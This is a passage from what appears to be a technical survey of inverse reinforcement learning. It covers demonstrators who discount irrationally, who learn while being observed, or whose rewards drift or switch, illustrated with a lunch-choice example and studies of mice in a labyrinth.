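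An assistant designed to help this person act on their long-term interests might plan with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. With the true rewards, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9. With the alternative rewards, the best plan is to buy the membership and never use it. Even knowing exactly how the person discounts, an observer can't tell from their behaviour whether they are failing to do something they value or avoiding something they dislike.

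Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very common. In almost any environment where every episode ends after a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the demonstrator's discounting but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The result applies to naive, sophisticated and resolute demonstrators who choose by the Boltzmann formula, unless the weight they give to the next step equals the exponential discount factor.

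The simulations in *Human irrationality* were more encouraging partly because the observer had a short list of possible rewards, with most of them fixed at zero. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows any reward for any step, including a large penalty for the effects of exercise. An observer who is confident that people like being fit can rule that penalty out. It would also help if the environment were different and the benefits came during the exercise. The person with the true rewards would then value a session at 14 and almost always stay, while someone with the alternative rewards would value it at −6 and go home.

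## Agents that are still learning while they are observed

Unlike someone with a fixed planning limit, someone who is still learning eventually stops repeating a mistake, so no single policy describes everything they do. Suppose a newcomer eats equally often at the stall and the canteen for 40 days, then goes to the stall on each of the next 60. Their tastes don't change. A Boltzmann observer with $\beta = 1$ who pools all 100 days counts 80 lunches at the stall and 20 at the canteen, and infers

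$$D = \ln(80/20) = 1.39.$$

This estimate depends on when the observer stops counting. It would have been 0 on day 40. If the person keeps going to the stall, it will be 2.20 after 200 days and 3.89 after 1,000, although nothing about the person has changed since day 41.

The order of the choices shows that the pooled model is wrong. If $D$ were 1.39, the person would choose the stall on 80% of days, and the chance of 60 stall lunches in a row would be about one in 650,000. But rejecting the model doesn't give the observer a better estimate. Someone who planned from the start to try each place 20 times and then stay with the better one would leave the same record whether the stall was better by 2 or by 0.02. Someone whose tastes changed on day 41 would also leave this record, but in this example the reward stays fixed.

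### Learners with little regret

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer in such cases. Their learner acts for $T$ steps and receives a reward after each one. A given action always earns the same reward. The observer sees the learner's states and actions but never the rewards, and before each step $t$ produces an estimate $R_t$ of the true reward $R^\star$. With several states, the observer estimates the Q-function instead.

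They measure the observer's error in three ways, from the least demanding to the most:

- The best-response distance is the reward lost by someone who takes the best action according to $R_t$ instead of the truly best one.
- The KL divergence compares the Boltzmann policies that $R_t$ and $R^\star$ produce.
- The norm-based error is the largest mistake about any single action's reward.

Each measure adds up the errors over all $T$ steps. The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than $T$, because the average error per step then shrinks to zero.

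Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose in any way at all, provided that it doesn't lose much compared with always taking the best action:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^\star(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^\star(a_t) \;\leq\; f(T),$$

where $f(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The left-hand side is called the regret.

The observer can find this learner's best action just by copying the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the estimated reward $R_t$ to 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. An observer who follows these estimates repeats the learner's choices one step late, and so loses what the learner lost, plus any loss from a first guess made before seeing any choices. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best-response distance is at most $1 + f(T)$. If the stall is better by 0.5 per lunch, the newcomer loses 10 over their 20 canteen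 lunches, and the observer loses at most 10.5.

For several states, the paper gives a similar limit of $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, arguing that the observer needs one blind guess in each. This limit can't hold in every environment, because the argument works only if the observer can recover from a wrong guess. Suppose the first action leads to one of two rooms, with no way back. One room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. A learner who picks the right room has no regret, but an observer who guesses wrong before seeing anything loses almost $T$.

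Even with a single state, an observer can't recover the size of the reward differences. If one person values the stall at 1 and the canteen at 0, and another values both at 0.5, both can go to the stall every day without regret. Their behaviour is then identical, so any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.25 per day on average for one of them, and watching for longer doesn't help. The KL divergence fails for the same reason, since under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ the first person would choose the stall 73% of the time and the second 50%.

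A known limit on regret does give an upper bound on $D$. If the observer knows that the newcomer's regret over 100 days is at most 10, then $20D \leq 10$, so $D$ is at most 0.5. The limit gives no lower bound, because a person who barely cares can explore for as long as they like without losing much.

### Reading the moment of decision

An observer can infer a learner's reward much better if it knows how the learner decides when to stop exploring. Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether a reward could be inferred "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can when the learner uses certain standard algorithms for choosing between options with unknown, variable rewards.

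One such algorithm tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward is clearly lower than the best one's. After $n$ tries of each, "clearly" means by at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

When the learner drops an option, the difference between the averages must be close to this threshold, because it was still below the threshold one round earlier. The observer can therefore use the threshold as an estimate of the difference in reward. Suppose the newcomer follows this rule with $T = 100$, and their enjoyment of meals at either place typically varies by about 1 from day to day. If they give up on the canteen after 20 visits to each place, the estimated difference is 1.36, compared with 2.71 if they had given up after five. The pooled estimate of 1.39 is close to 1.36 by coincidence, and only the pooled estimate rises with every further lunch at the stall.

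Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. No method can beat that rate in general, and even an observer who saw every reward would do only slightly better. The observer therefore learns least about the options that the learner drops fastest, and learns more from a learner who spends longer on bad options. In simulated battery tests with 20 ways of charging, the estimates of battery life improved as the experiments went on.

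The method depends heavily on the assumed rule. If the observer doesn't know how cautious the learner is, they can work out the thresholds only up to a common factor, which still allows conclusions such as "this option is twice as far behind as that one". If the observer knows only that the learner explores efficiently, and works from the number of tries alone, the error may never shrink. Engineers know which algorithm ran their battery tests, but nobody knows what rule a person follows when choosing lunch. Guo and colleagues leave learners who choose partly at random, as people do, to future work.

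### Learners who approach Boltzmann rationality

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner does choose at random. At step $t$ it applies the Boltzmann formula to its own estimate $\hat R_t$ of the reward. Its estimates improve over time, so that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|\hat R_t(a) - R^\star(a)\big| \;\leq\; f(T),$$

where $f$ again grows more slowly than $T$.

For this learner, the observer can recover how much the rewards differ by pooling the whole record and applying the Boltzmann formula, as in the lunch example. Pooling works because the learner never stops trying any option. It keeps going to the canteen at a rate that depends on how much worse the canteen is, so the observer can use later days to correct the impression formed from the early ones.

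The correction can be slow. Suppose $D$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1, and the person thinks the two places are equally good for 40 days before learning the truth. After that, they choose the stall 73% of the time. The pooled estimate of $D$ is about 0.57 after 100 days, 0.95 after 1,000 and 0.995 after 10,000. An observer who knew that the learning ended on day 40 could drop the first 40 days and avoid this bias.

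The proof splits the observer's error into the same two parts, chance variation in the choices and the learner's own past errors. With high probability, the largest mistake at step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right).$$

Here $L$ is a logarithmic factor, and $\kappa_t$ is the smallest share of choices that any action gets, either in the record so far or under the true Boltzmann policy. Both parts of the bound shrink as $t$ grows, but the bound is loose. After 1,000 lunches, the first part alone allows an error of 1.1 at 95% confidence, while the actual bias in the example is 0.05. The bound applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it becomes looser when some action is very rare. With several states, a similar result holds for the Q-function, with less weight on states that the learner seldom visits.

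Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the other two error measures as open problems for this learner. An observer who knows every reward accurately also knows roughly which action is best and what the Boltzmann policy is, but their conjectures would give a stronger guarantee. For a single state, the total KL divergence would grow at most in proportion to $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This limit would apply from the first step and include no penalty for rare actions. They conjecture a similar limit for several states.

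They also argue that any bound $f(T)$ on the divergence carries over to the best-response distance at the same rate, but their proof supports only a rate of about $\sqrt{T f(T)}$. The conjectured $\sqrt{T}$ bound on the divergence would then give a $T^{3/4}$ bound on the distance, which still grows slowly enough for the average error to vanish.

The model is a strange description of people because its learner ends up knowing the rewards perfectly but goes on making random mistakes forever, at a rate $\beta$ that the observer must know. It doesn't fit the newcomer who settles on the stall and never chooses another.

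### When a learner reveals more than an expert

An observer who also sees the outcomes of a learner's actions can use the learner's reactions to them. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) illustrates this with a person choosing between two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are switched. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

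Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, with $\beta = 1$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an apple lover who knows how the buttons work presses A 83% of the time. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the buttons make no difference, so this person presses each half the time and the observer learns nothing.

A beginner's first press is uninformative because they don't know what the buttons do. Suppose they press A, get an apple, and use the apple's value to them as their estimate for A, while still valuing B at 0. They then press A again 73% of the time if they like apples and 27% of the time if they don't. These figures are the same for every $\epsilon$ because they depend on the fruit the person actually got. The expert is therefore more informative than the beginner when the buttons are reliable, but less informative when they aren't.

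Observing someone learn can also remove some of the ambiguity that optimal behaviour leaves. Giles and Chan built an environment with four possible rewards that all lead to the same Boltzmann policy, so an expert's behaviour could never separate them. After 500 demonstrations by a simulated learner with $\beta = 5$, the observer was almost certain of the right one. In the lunch example, adding 10 to the value of both places doesn't change the choices of someone who knows them both. But a newcomer who starts by valuing everything at 0 will keep returning to the first place they try, because 10 is better than 0. The observer can infer the higher values from this only if they know the newcomer's starting estimates.

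In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner revealed more about the reward than the expert when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$) and less when they were precise ($\beta = 10$). In small random environments, each of the learner's demonstrations was less informative than the expert's, but 200 of them together were more informative. Giles and Chan explain that the expert's demonstrations repeatedly give evidence about the best behaviour, while the learner's changes give weaker evidence about many different experiences.

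These gains disappear if the observer doesn't know that the demonstrator is learning. In the grid, an observer who treated the learner as an expert gave the true reward a probability barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad. Errors about the details of learning did much less harm. When the observer misjudged how far the learner credited an action with later rewards, the true reward still had a probability of at least 20% over most of the range tested. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew $\beta$.

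For the observer who expected an expert, the earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them, although the unrecorded rehearsals would be useful data for an observer with a good model of learning.

An observer who knows the learner's update rule exactly can work out the size of the reward from the size of each change in the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer sees the policy after every update and looks for the reward that explains the whole sequence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), by Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, has to estimate the policies from behaviour, which is hard when the changes are small. For example, if a person who is equally likely to choose either of two lunches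 gets a reward of 1 from the stall meal and adjusts with a learning rate of 0.1, their chance of choosing the stall rises only from 50% to 51.2%.

Sivakumar and colleagues pool neighbouring demonstrations into bundles. A larger bundle reduces noise but mixes policies that differ more, so the best size depends on how fast the learner changes. The observer must also know the learning rate, since assuming half the true rate would double the inferred reward.

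### Helping someone who is still learning

An assistant that mistakes a person's learning for random error can stop them from learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person suggests an option, a robot decides which option they actually get, and only the person sees the reward. If the person already knows what they like and errs at random, the robot can safely pick their most frequent suggestion. This can fail with a newcomer who is choosing between a canteen and a food stall and always suggests whichever has been better so far. After a bad first meal at the stall, they keep suggesting the canteen. The robot treats this as a settled preference and keeps choosing the canteen, so neither of them finds out that the stall is usually better.

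The robot can avoid this by making the person try every option from time to time, but less and less often. This works as long as the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot that ignored the person's learning did worse than no robot for four of the five learning strategies. The easiest person to help was one who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure. This person does badly alone because they abandon good options after one disappointment. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last reward was good, so it can do the learning for them. With its help, this person lost 3.5 over the 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without help.

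### Skill that varies between people and situations

An observer could also treat a learner in its early days as a less competent demonstrator, with a lower $\beta$. Several methods let $\beta$ vary, but between people or situations rather than over time. With all of them, as with the original lunch record, the observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward from the choices.

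The problem is common in the training of language models, where people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker $i$ a competence $\beta_i$ between −1 and 1, and model the chance that the worker prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$ as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta_i (r_w - r_l))}.$$

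A worker with a negative $\beta_i$ tends to pick the worse answer. If one worker prefers $w$ 80% of the time and another 60%, the first is 3.4 times as competent, but the scale of the rewards remains unknown. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to have a standard size. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta_i$ would still fit the workers' choices equally well, so the observer also has to assume, for example, that most workers are trying to give good answers.

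In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let competence depend on facts about the worker, such as age. The observer knows a nonzero part of the formula for competence in advance, which fixes the scale. The rewards must also be a weighted sum of known features.

Workers may differ in what they want as well as in how reliably they choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator a personal deviation from a shared true reward, in addition to a personal $\beta$. If two colleagues act as though $D$ were 0.5 and 1.5, the shared value could be 1, with deviations of −0.5 and 0.5. It could also be 0, with deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations, which favours a shared value of 1, but they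 don't guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

In their grid simulations, policies based on the new method performed 30% better on average than policies from standard IRL, which can do only as well as the average demonstrator. However, they drew the deviations from a distribution with a mean of zero, so the demonstrators' errors tended to cancel out. If everyone in an office overrates the stall by 0.5, the method will treat that 0.5 as part of what they want.

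A person can also be skilled in one situation and clumsy in another. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state, and makes both $\beta(s)$ and the reward weighted sums of the same features. With a single demonstrator, the two sums are interchangeable, so the data can't distinguish skill from reward. Lerner therefore uses several people who share a reward but differ in skill, so that what they have in common must be the reward.

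This works only because the features limit how skill can vary. If $\beta(s)$ could take any value in each state, a group of people who are all careless about lunch would look just like a group who don't much mind what they eat. The evidence is thin. Lerner reports one small simulation in which the method recovered the right values, and describes most of the other experiments as plans. The method also assumes that nobody gains skill during data collection, so it doesn't cover the newcomer who spends 40 days finding out where to eat.

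## Rewards that drift or switch during observation

The learners in the previous section changed their behaviour while their tastes stayed the same, but tastes can change too. Suppose someone eats at the park stall on 45 of 50 days, and then on only 5 of the next 50. With $\beta = 1$, their preference for the stall was $D = \ln(45/5) = 2.20$ in the first half and $-2.20$ in the second. An observer who pools the record counts 50 lunches at each place and infers that $D = 0$, which is wrong for all 100 days. An assistant relying on this estimate would treat the two places as equally good on day 101, and whenever it picked the stall, the person would get 2.20 less reward than at the other place.

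The order of the days shows that the pooled estimate is wrong, as it did with the newcomer in the previous section. The observer can drop the assumption of a fixed reward, but then has to decide how much to let the reward change.

### Why unlimited change explains nothing

Suppose the observer fits a separate $D$ for every day. Each day has only one choice, so the best estimate is $+\infty$ if the lunch was from the stall and $-\infty$ if it was from the canteen. These estimates fit the record perfectly but provide no information about day 101.

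Weekly estimates are not much better. Someone who always prefers the stall by 0.85 has a 17% chance of going there all five days of a working week, which gives an infinite estimate, and a 13% chance of going only twice, which gives −0.41. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, makes the same point about organisations that repeatedly divide up resources such as hospital beds. Small errors in the data can make separate estimates fluctuate, even if each period's decision is enough to determine the priorities behind it.

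More data would remove the noise but not the ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a maximum causal entropy demonstrator who acts for $T$ steps and follows the policy $\pi_t$ at step $t$. The following rewards explain this behaviour exactly:

$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a|s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\nu_{t+1}(s').$$

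The numbers $\nu_t(s)$ can take any values, except that $\nu_T$ is 0. Infinitely many changing rewards therefore fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The $\nu$ terms are the potential shaping from the first section, with a new potential at every step, and they can make a constant reward look like a changing one. Every method for changing rewards has to restrict how the reward changes, and the methods differ mainly in that restriction.

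### Slow changes in a mixture of goals

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) build the reward from a few fixed maps. Each map $u_k$ gives a number to every place, and its weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ moves a little at each step:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \epsilon_{k,t} \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

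One map might reward the place where an animal finds water, and another might reward its home. In a maze with 127 places and 500 time steps, an unrestricted reward has 63,500 numbers, while two maps and their weights have only 1,254.

The observer starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more likely, with a penalty on large values. It then adjusts the weights, with a penalty on the squared change from each step to the next, and alternates between the two until the estimates settle. The observer chooses $\sigma$ and the number of maps by checking which values best predict trips left out of the fitting.

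Ashwood and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated trips through a grid of 25 squares. Over 50 steps, the reward for water fell and the reward for home rose. The method recovered both reward maps and how their weights changed over time. A model with three maps predicted the held-out trips as well as a model with two, so the researchers used two to match the simulation.

Because the penalty is squared, spreading a change evenly over 40 days incurs one-fortieth of the penalty for making it overnight. Unless $\sigma$ is large, the model would therefore smooth out a sudden change. In the lunch example, the person's estimated taste for the stall would decline over several weeks around day 50.

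The researchers then applied the method to recordings of 20 mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one of the dead ends. The other ten were not thirsty and had no water port. Each group moved freely for seven hours. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. For the others, it found a map that rewarded exploration.

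### Switching between separate goals

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an animal has a few reward functions, called intentions, and follows one at a time. At each step, the animal either keeps its intention or switches, with probabilities that depend only on the current intention.

The fitting again alternates between two calculations. The observer uses the current estimates of the rewards and switching probabilities to work out how likely each intention was at each step. It then refits each reward, giving more weight to steps where its intention was likely, and updates the switching probabilities.

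In the lunch example, suppose the two intentions have $D = 2.20$ and $D = -2.20$, and the chance of switching is 1% a day. If the observer is sure that the person preferred the stall yesterday, one canteen lunch raises the probability of a switch to only 8%, because even a person who prefers the stall goes to the canteen one day in ten. A second canteen lunch in a row raises it to 48%, and a third to 89%. An observer with the complete record can also use later days to estimate when the switch happened.

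Zhu and colleagues compared this model with dynamic IRL on a simulated grid, where the demonstrator sometimes gave up on its destination after hitting a barrier. The switching model predicted held-out moves better. But it did better than dynamic IRL even with a single fixed reward, so part of its advantage came from solving for the reward differently. Dynamic IRL estimated the true state values more accurately than the switching model under one of the two intentions, with an error of 3.0 compared with 5.6, but did badly under the other.

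On the mouse recordings, the switching model again gave held-out moves a higher probability than dynamic IRL did. Two intentions per group scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The thirsty mice usually began a trip by heading for the water and later returned to the entrance and stayed there, so Zhu and colleagues call the two intentions "thirsty" and "tired". The other mice switched from exploring to the "tired" intention.

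Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve does, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. In dynamic IRL, the weights at step $t$ are the same for every trip, so the model can't represent one mouse turning back after a minute and another after five. If every mouse switched suddenly but at a different time, the average would still look gradual, and the average probability of the thirsty intention does fall gradually in the switching model's own results. The switching model may therefore have performed better because it allows each trip its own timing, even if the changes within a trip are smooth.

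Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue for smooth change. They describe behaviour as a mixture of reusable patterns, such as turning and grooming, whose weights vary over time. On videos of mice moving freely, their mixtures matched human labels of the behaviour better than three rival methods, including one that assigns a single label to each moment. But they didn't infer rewards from the videos, so this is evidence about how mice move, and a mouse may well switch suddenly between goals while moving smoothly between postures. In the labyrinth experiment, they divided the recordings into seeking water, going home and exploring before they fitted the model, so they couldn't test whether goals change smoothly.

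### Switches that depend on the past

In Zhu and colleagues' model, a mouse that has been running for an hour is no more likely to become tired than one that has just started. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is and its reward depend on where it has been. Their model predicted real and simulated animal behaviour better than models without this history. However, it treats each sequence of recent places as a separate state, so remembering two places in the labyrinth increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

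*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent neural network to summarise the past. At each step, the network updates its summary with the latest observation and gives a weight to each intention. The observer combines these weights with how well each intention explains the animal's move, then refits the rewards as before.

They first tested the model on a simulated demonstrator with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier raised its chance of changing goals by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The recurrent model predicted held-out moves best, followed by Zhu and colleagues' model. The recovered rewards tell a more mixed story:

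| Model | Error for the "reach the goal" reward | Error for the "give up" reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent switching | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Memoryless switching | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

These errors measure how far the inferred state values are from the true ones. A model with a single reward had the lowest error for the first goal, presumably because the demonstrator always started with that goal, but it gave no separate estimate for the second.

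Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps. They scored each model by the average log probability it assigned to the held-out moves. With three intentions, the recurrent model scored −0.65 and Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 52% and 48% for the move the mouse made. With a single intention, the recurrent model scored −0.87, or about 42%.

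The recurrent model's score may be too high. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the move that the mouse makes at that step. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between a stall and a canteen for lunch, and a model has one intention that picks the stall 90% of the time and another that picks the canteen 90% of the time. A network that receives today's choice as input can select the matching intention and appear to predict the coin toss with 90% confidence. Unless the test withholds the current move from the network, the score partly measures this hindsight.

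The prediction score is also little help in deciding how many goals the mice have, because it kept improving with every added intention, reaching −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains had started to level off and because they could recognise the three as seeking water, going home and exploring. They also applied the model to recordings of people operating a robot arm, where the score rose steadily from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six. They used four for these recordings, which they identified as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. With more than four, the segments became too short to interpret.

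### The fewest switches that fit

An observer who doesn't want to choose the number of goals in advance can look for the reward that changes least often. Checking every combination of switching times would take far too long, but Shehab and colleagues show that a simple method finds this reward in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

The method starts at the last step and finds the longest final stretch of behaviour that one reward can explain. It marks a switch at the start of that stretch and repeats the search on the earlier steps. Testing whether one reward can explain a stretch involves only linear equations. Choosing a shorter stretch would never reduce the total number of switches, because a reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it.

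This argument also requires that the rewards for later steps never limit how far back the next stretch can extend. Shehab and colleagues' proof meets this requirement by altering the reward at a single step, which would itself introduce a switch. But applying the same potential shaping at every step of the stretch meets it without a switch, so the result still holds.

The method needs a lot of data because the observer has to estimate the policy separately at each time step, from many repetitions of the same episode. Shehab and colleagues simulated a demonstrator whose reward switched five times in 50 steps on a grid of 25 squares. To allow for sampling error, they accepted any reward whose predicted policy was close enough to the estimated one.

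| Episodes observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With too little data, the method misses real changes rather than reporting false ones. But an animal can't repeat an episode 200,000 times. Even in the lunch example, which has only one state and two options, the observer would need about 500 choices for each day at the confidence level in these experiments before the error margin excluded a probability of zero for the less popular place. Those choices would have to come from 500 people whose tastes all changed on the same day. The switching models can work with far less data because they assume that the same few rewards return in every recording.

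### Following a reward as it changes

An assistant can't wait for a complete record before it estimates what someone wants, but it can keep adjusting its estimate slightly after every choice. Suppose it adds $\mu$ times the difference between what the person did (1 for the stall, 0 for the canteen) and the probability that its current estimate gave to the stall. A larger $\mu$ makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it noisier. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the estimate takes about 36 days to cross zero after the person's taste switches on day 51, and it typically varies by about 0.2 in settled periods. If $\mu$ is 0.5, it takes about a week but varies by about 0.5.

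Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses an observer that uses a constant step size to learn the reward of a demonstrator that is adjusting its behaviour, such as a radar that tunes its own settings. The observer sees noisy measurements of the direction in which the demonstrator's reward increases, which are much more informative than a list of choices. The reward jumps between several functions at random times. If the jumps are rare compared with the observer's step size, the observer can treat the reward as nearly constant. If the two rates are similar, the estimate follows the jumps with a delay. If the jumps are much faster, the observer learns only the average reward, so someone whose taste reversed every other day would again appear indifferent.

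Cha gives guarantees for a similar method in terms of regret, which here means how much worse the observer's estimates explain the decisions than some alternative. Over $T$ decisions, the regret compared with the best fixed set of priorities grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. That is little comfort in the lunch example, where the best fixed estimate is $D = 0$. The more useful comparison is with priorities that change over time. If $\theta_t$ stands for these priorities at time $t$, the limit is proportional to

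$$\sqrt{T}\,(1 + V_T), \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert.$$

The total change $V_T$ is 4.4 for the person whose taste reverses once, however long the observer watches, so the average regret shrinks to zero. If the person's taste moved by 0.01 every day, $V_T$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and the limit on total regret would grow faster than the number of lunches. The guarantee is therefore useful for occasional shocks or for drift that slows down, but not for steady drift. It also covers only how well the estimates explain the decisions, so the estimated priorities can still be far off if very different priorities explain the decisions almost equally well.

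For complete records, Cha proposes fitting all the periods together, with a penalty on the distance between neighbouring estimates. If the penalty is on the distance itself and not its square, one jump of 4.4 is penalized as much as 44 moves of 0.1. The observer's choice of penalty therefore partly determines whether the result looks like a sudden switch or a slow drift. In Cha's simulations, linking the periods this way gave a compromise between a fixed estimate, which adapted too little, and separate estimates, which varied too much.

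### Changed tastes and changed reasoning

So far, the observer has attributed every change in behaviour to the reward, but from choices alone the observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the differences in reward. If the person's stall lunches had fallen from 90% to 75% of days, the logarithm of the odds would have halved, from 2.20 to 1.10. Their preference for the stall may have halved, or they may like it just as much but have become more careless. In the original example, $D$ changed sign, which a change in $\beta$ cannot explain because $\beta$ is positive.

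A third option helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the person can also skip lunch. At first, the log-odds of choosing the stall and the canteen over skipping lunch are 2 and 1. If $\beta$ halves, both shrink in proportion. If the canteen gets worse, the ratio or the sign changes:

| | Stall | Canteen | No lunch | Log-odds against no lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2 and 1 |
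| $\beta$ halves | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1 and 0.5 |
| Canteen gets worse | 84% | 4% | 11% | 2 and −1 |

In the second row, the person chooses the canteen more often without liking it any better than before, so an observer who looked only at its share could easily mistake carelessness for a change in taste. The log-odds show that the relative rewards haven't changed. But they can't rule out that the person now cares half as much about everything, because multiplying all the rewards by the same factor has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

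Dynamic IRL has this problem. Ashwood and colleagues leave out $\beta$ because the size of the weights already determines how random the behaviour is. If a mouse gets tired and makes more mistakes, all of its weights shrink, and it seems to care less about both water and home. A researcher can check for this by seeing whether the weights rise and fall together. In the simulated grid, the weight on water fell while the weight on home rose, which a change in $\beta$ alone could not produce.

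The test also depends on the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person's tastes and $\beta$ stay the same, but the person now picks one of the three options at random on one day in five. The log-odds become 1.46 and 0.64, so their ratio rises from 2 to 2.3. An observer who considered only $\beta$ and the rewards would wrongly infer a change of taste. Forgetting, planning less far ahead or failing to notice an option can also change the ratio.

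Zhu and colleagues' third experiment shows that it can be hard to tell what has changed. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The model found three intentions. In "exploitation", a mouse usually stayed with a spout that gave water and left one that didn't. When "disengaged", it chose at random after a mistake. When "exploring", it switched sides whatever had happened last time. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time when exploiting, 64% when disengaged and 56% when exploring.

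The model represents each intention as a different reward function, but a mouse may have wanted water throughout. The "disengaged" pattern seems like a lapse in attention, and "exploring" seems like a way to find out where the water has gone, as in the previous section on learning. The three patterns usefully describe what the mice did, but they don't show that the mice wanted three different things.

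An observer could look for something whose value is unlikely to have changed. If a one-euro discount at the canteen used to shift the log-odds of a person's choice by 0.4 and now shifts them by 0.2, the person has probably become less careful. This assumes that a euro matters to them as much as before. The observer could also ask the person what they want, although people's answers can change too.

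### Hunger and other unrecorded states

A reward that seems to change may be a fixed reward that depends on something the observer hasn't recorded. Suppose the stall serves large portions and the canteen serves salads. Someone who always prefers a large meal when hungry and a salad when not will seem to change their taste from day to day. If the observer records hunger as part of the state, one reward function explains all of the choices:

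$$r_t(s,a) = r(s,h_t,a),$$

where $h_t$ is the person's hunger on day $t$. Ashwood and colleagues themselves give thirst, hunger and fatigue as the reasons why an animal's reward might drift.

An observer can turn any changing reward into a fixed one by adding the date to the state. A reward that depends on the date can then describe past behaviour as well as one that depends on hunger, but the two lead to different predictions because people's actions affect their hunger and not the date. Someone who has just eaten a large breakfast will want a salad at lunch, whatever day it is. An assistant that knows this will still buy food for tomorrow, while one that interprets the morning's lack of appetite as a lasting change of taste may leave the person with an empty fridge.

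The mouse models mostly leave out this connection. In dynamic IRL, the weights move at random, and in Zhu and colleagues' model, the chance of switching from "thirsty" to "tired" is the same whether or not the mouse has found water. The models that use history can learn that a visit to the water port makes a switch more likely, but the reason may not be a change in thirst. The port in the labyrinth gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that still wanted to drink had reason to leave and come back later. Because the timer was another unrecorded state, a mouse whose desire for water never changed could look as though it had switched goals.

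Experiments could separate these explanations. If researchers gave a mouse water just before a trip and it no longer headed for the port, thirst would be a better explanation than a goal that switches at random. The existing comparison between thirsty mice and others comes close, but the others had no water port, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have ignored the water.

### Demonstrators who foresee the change

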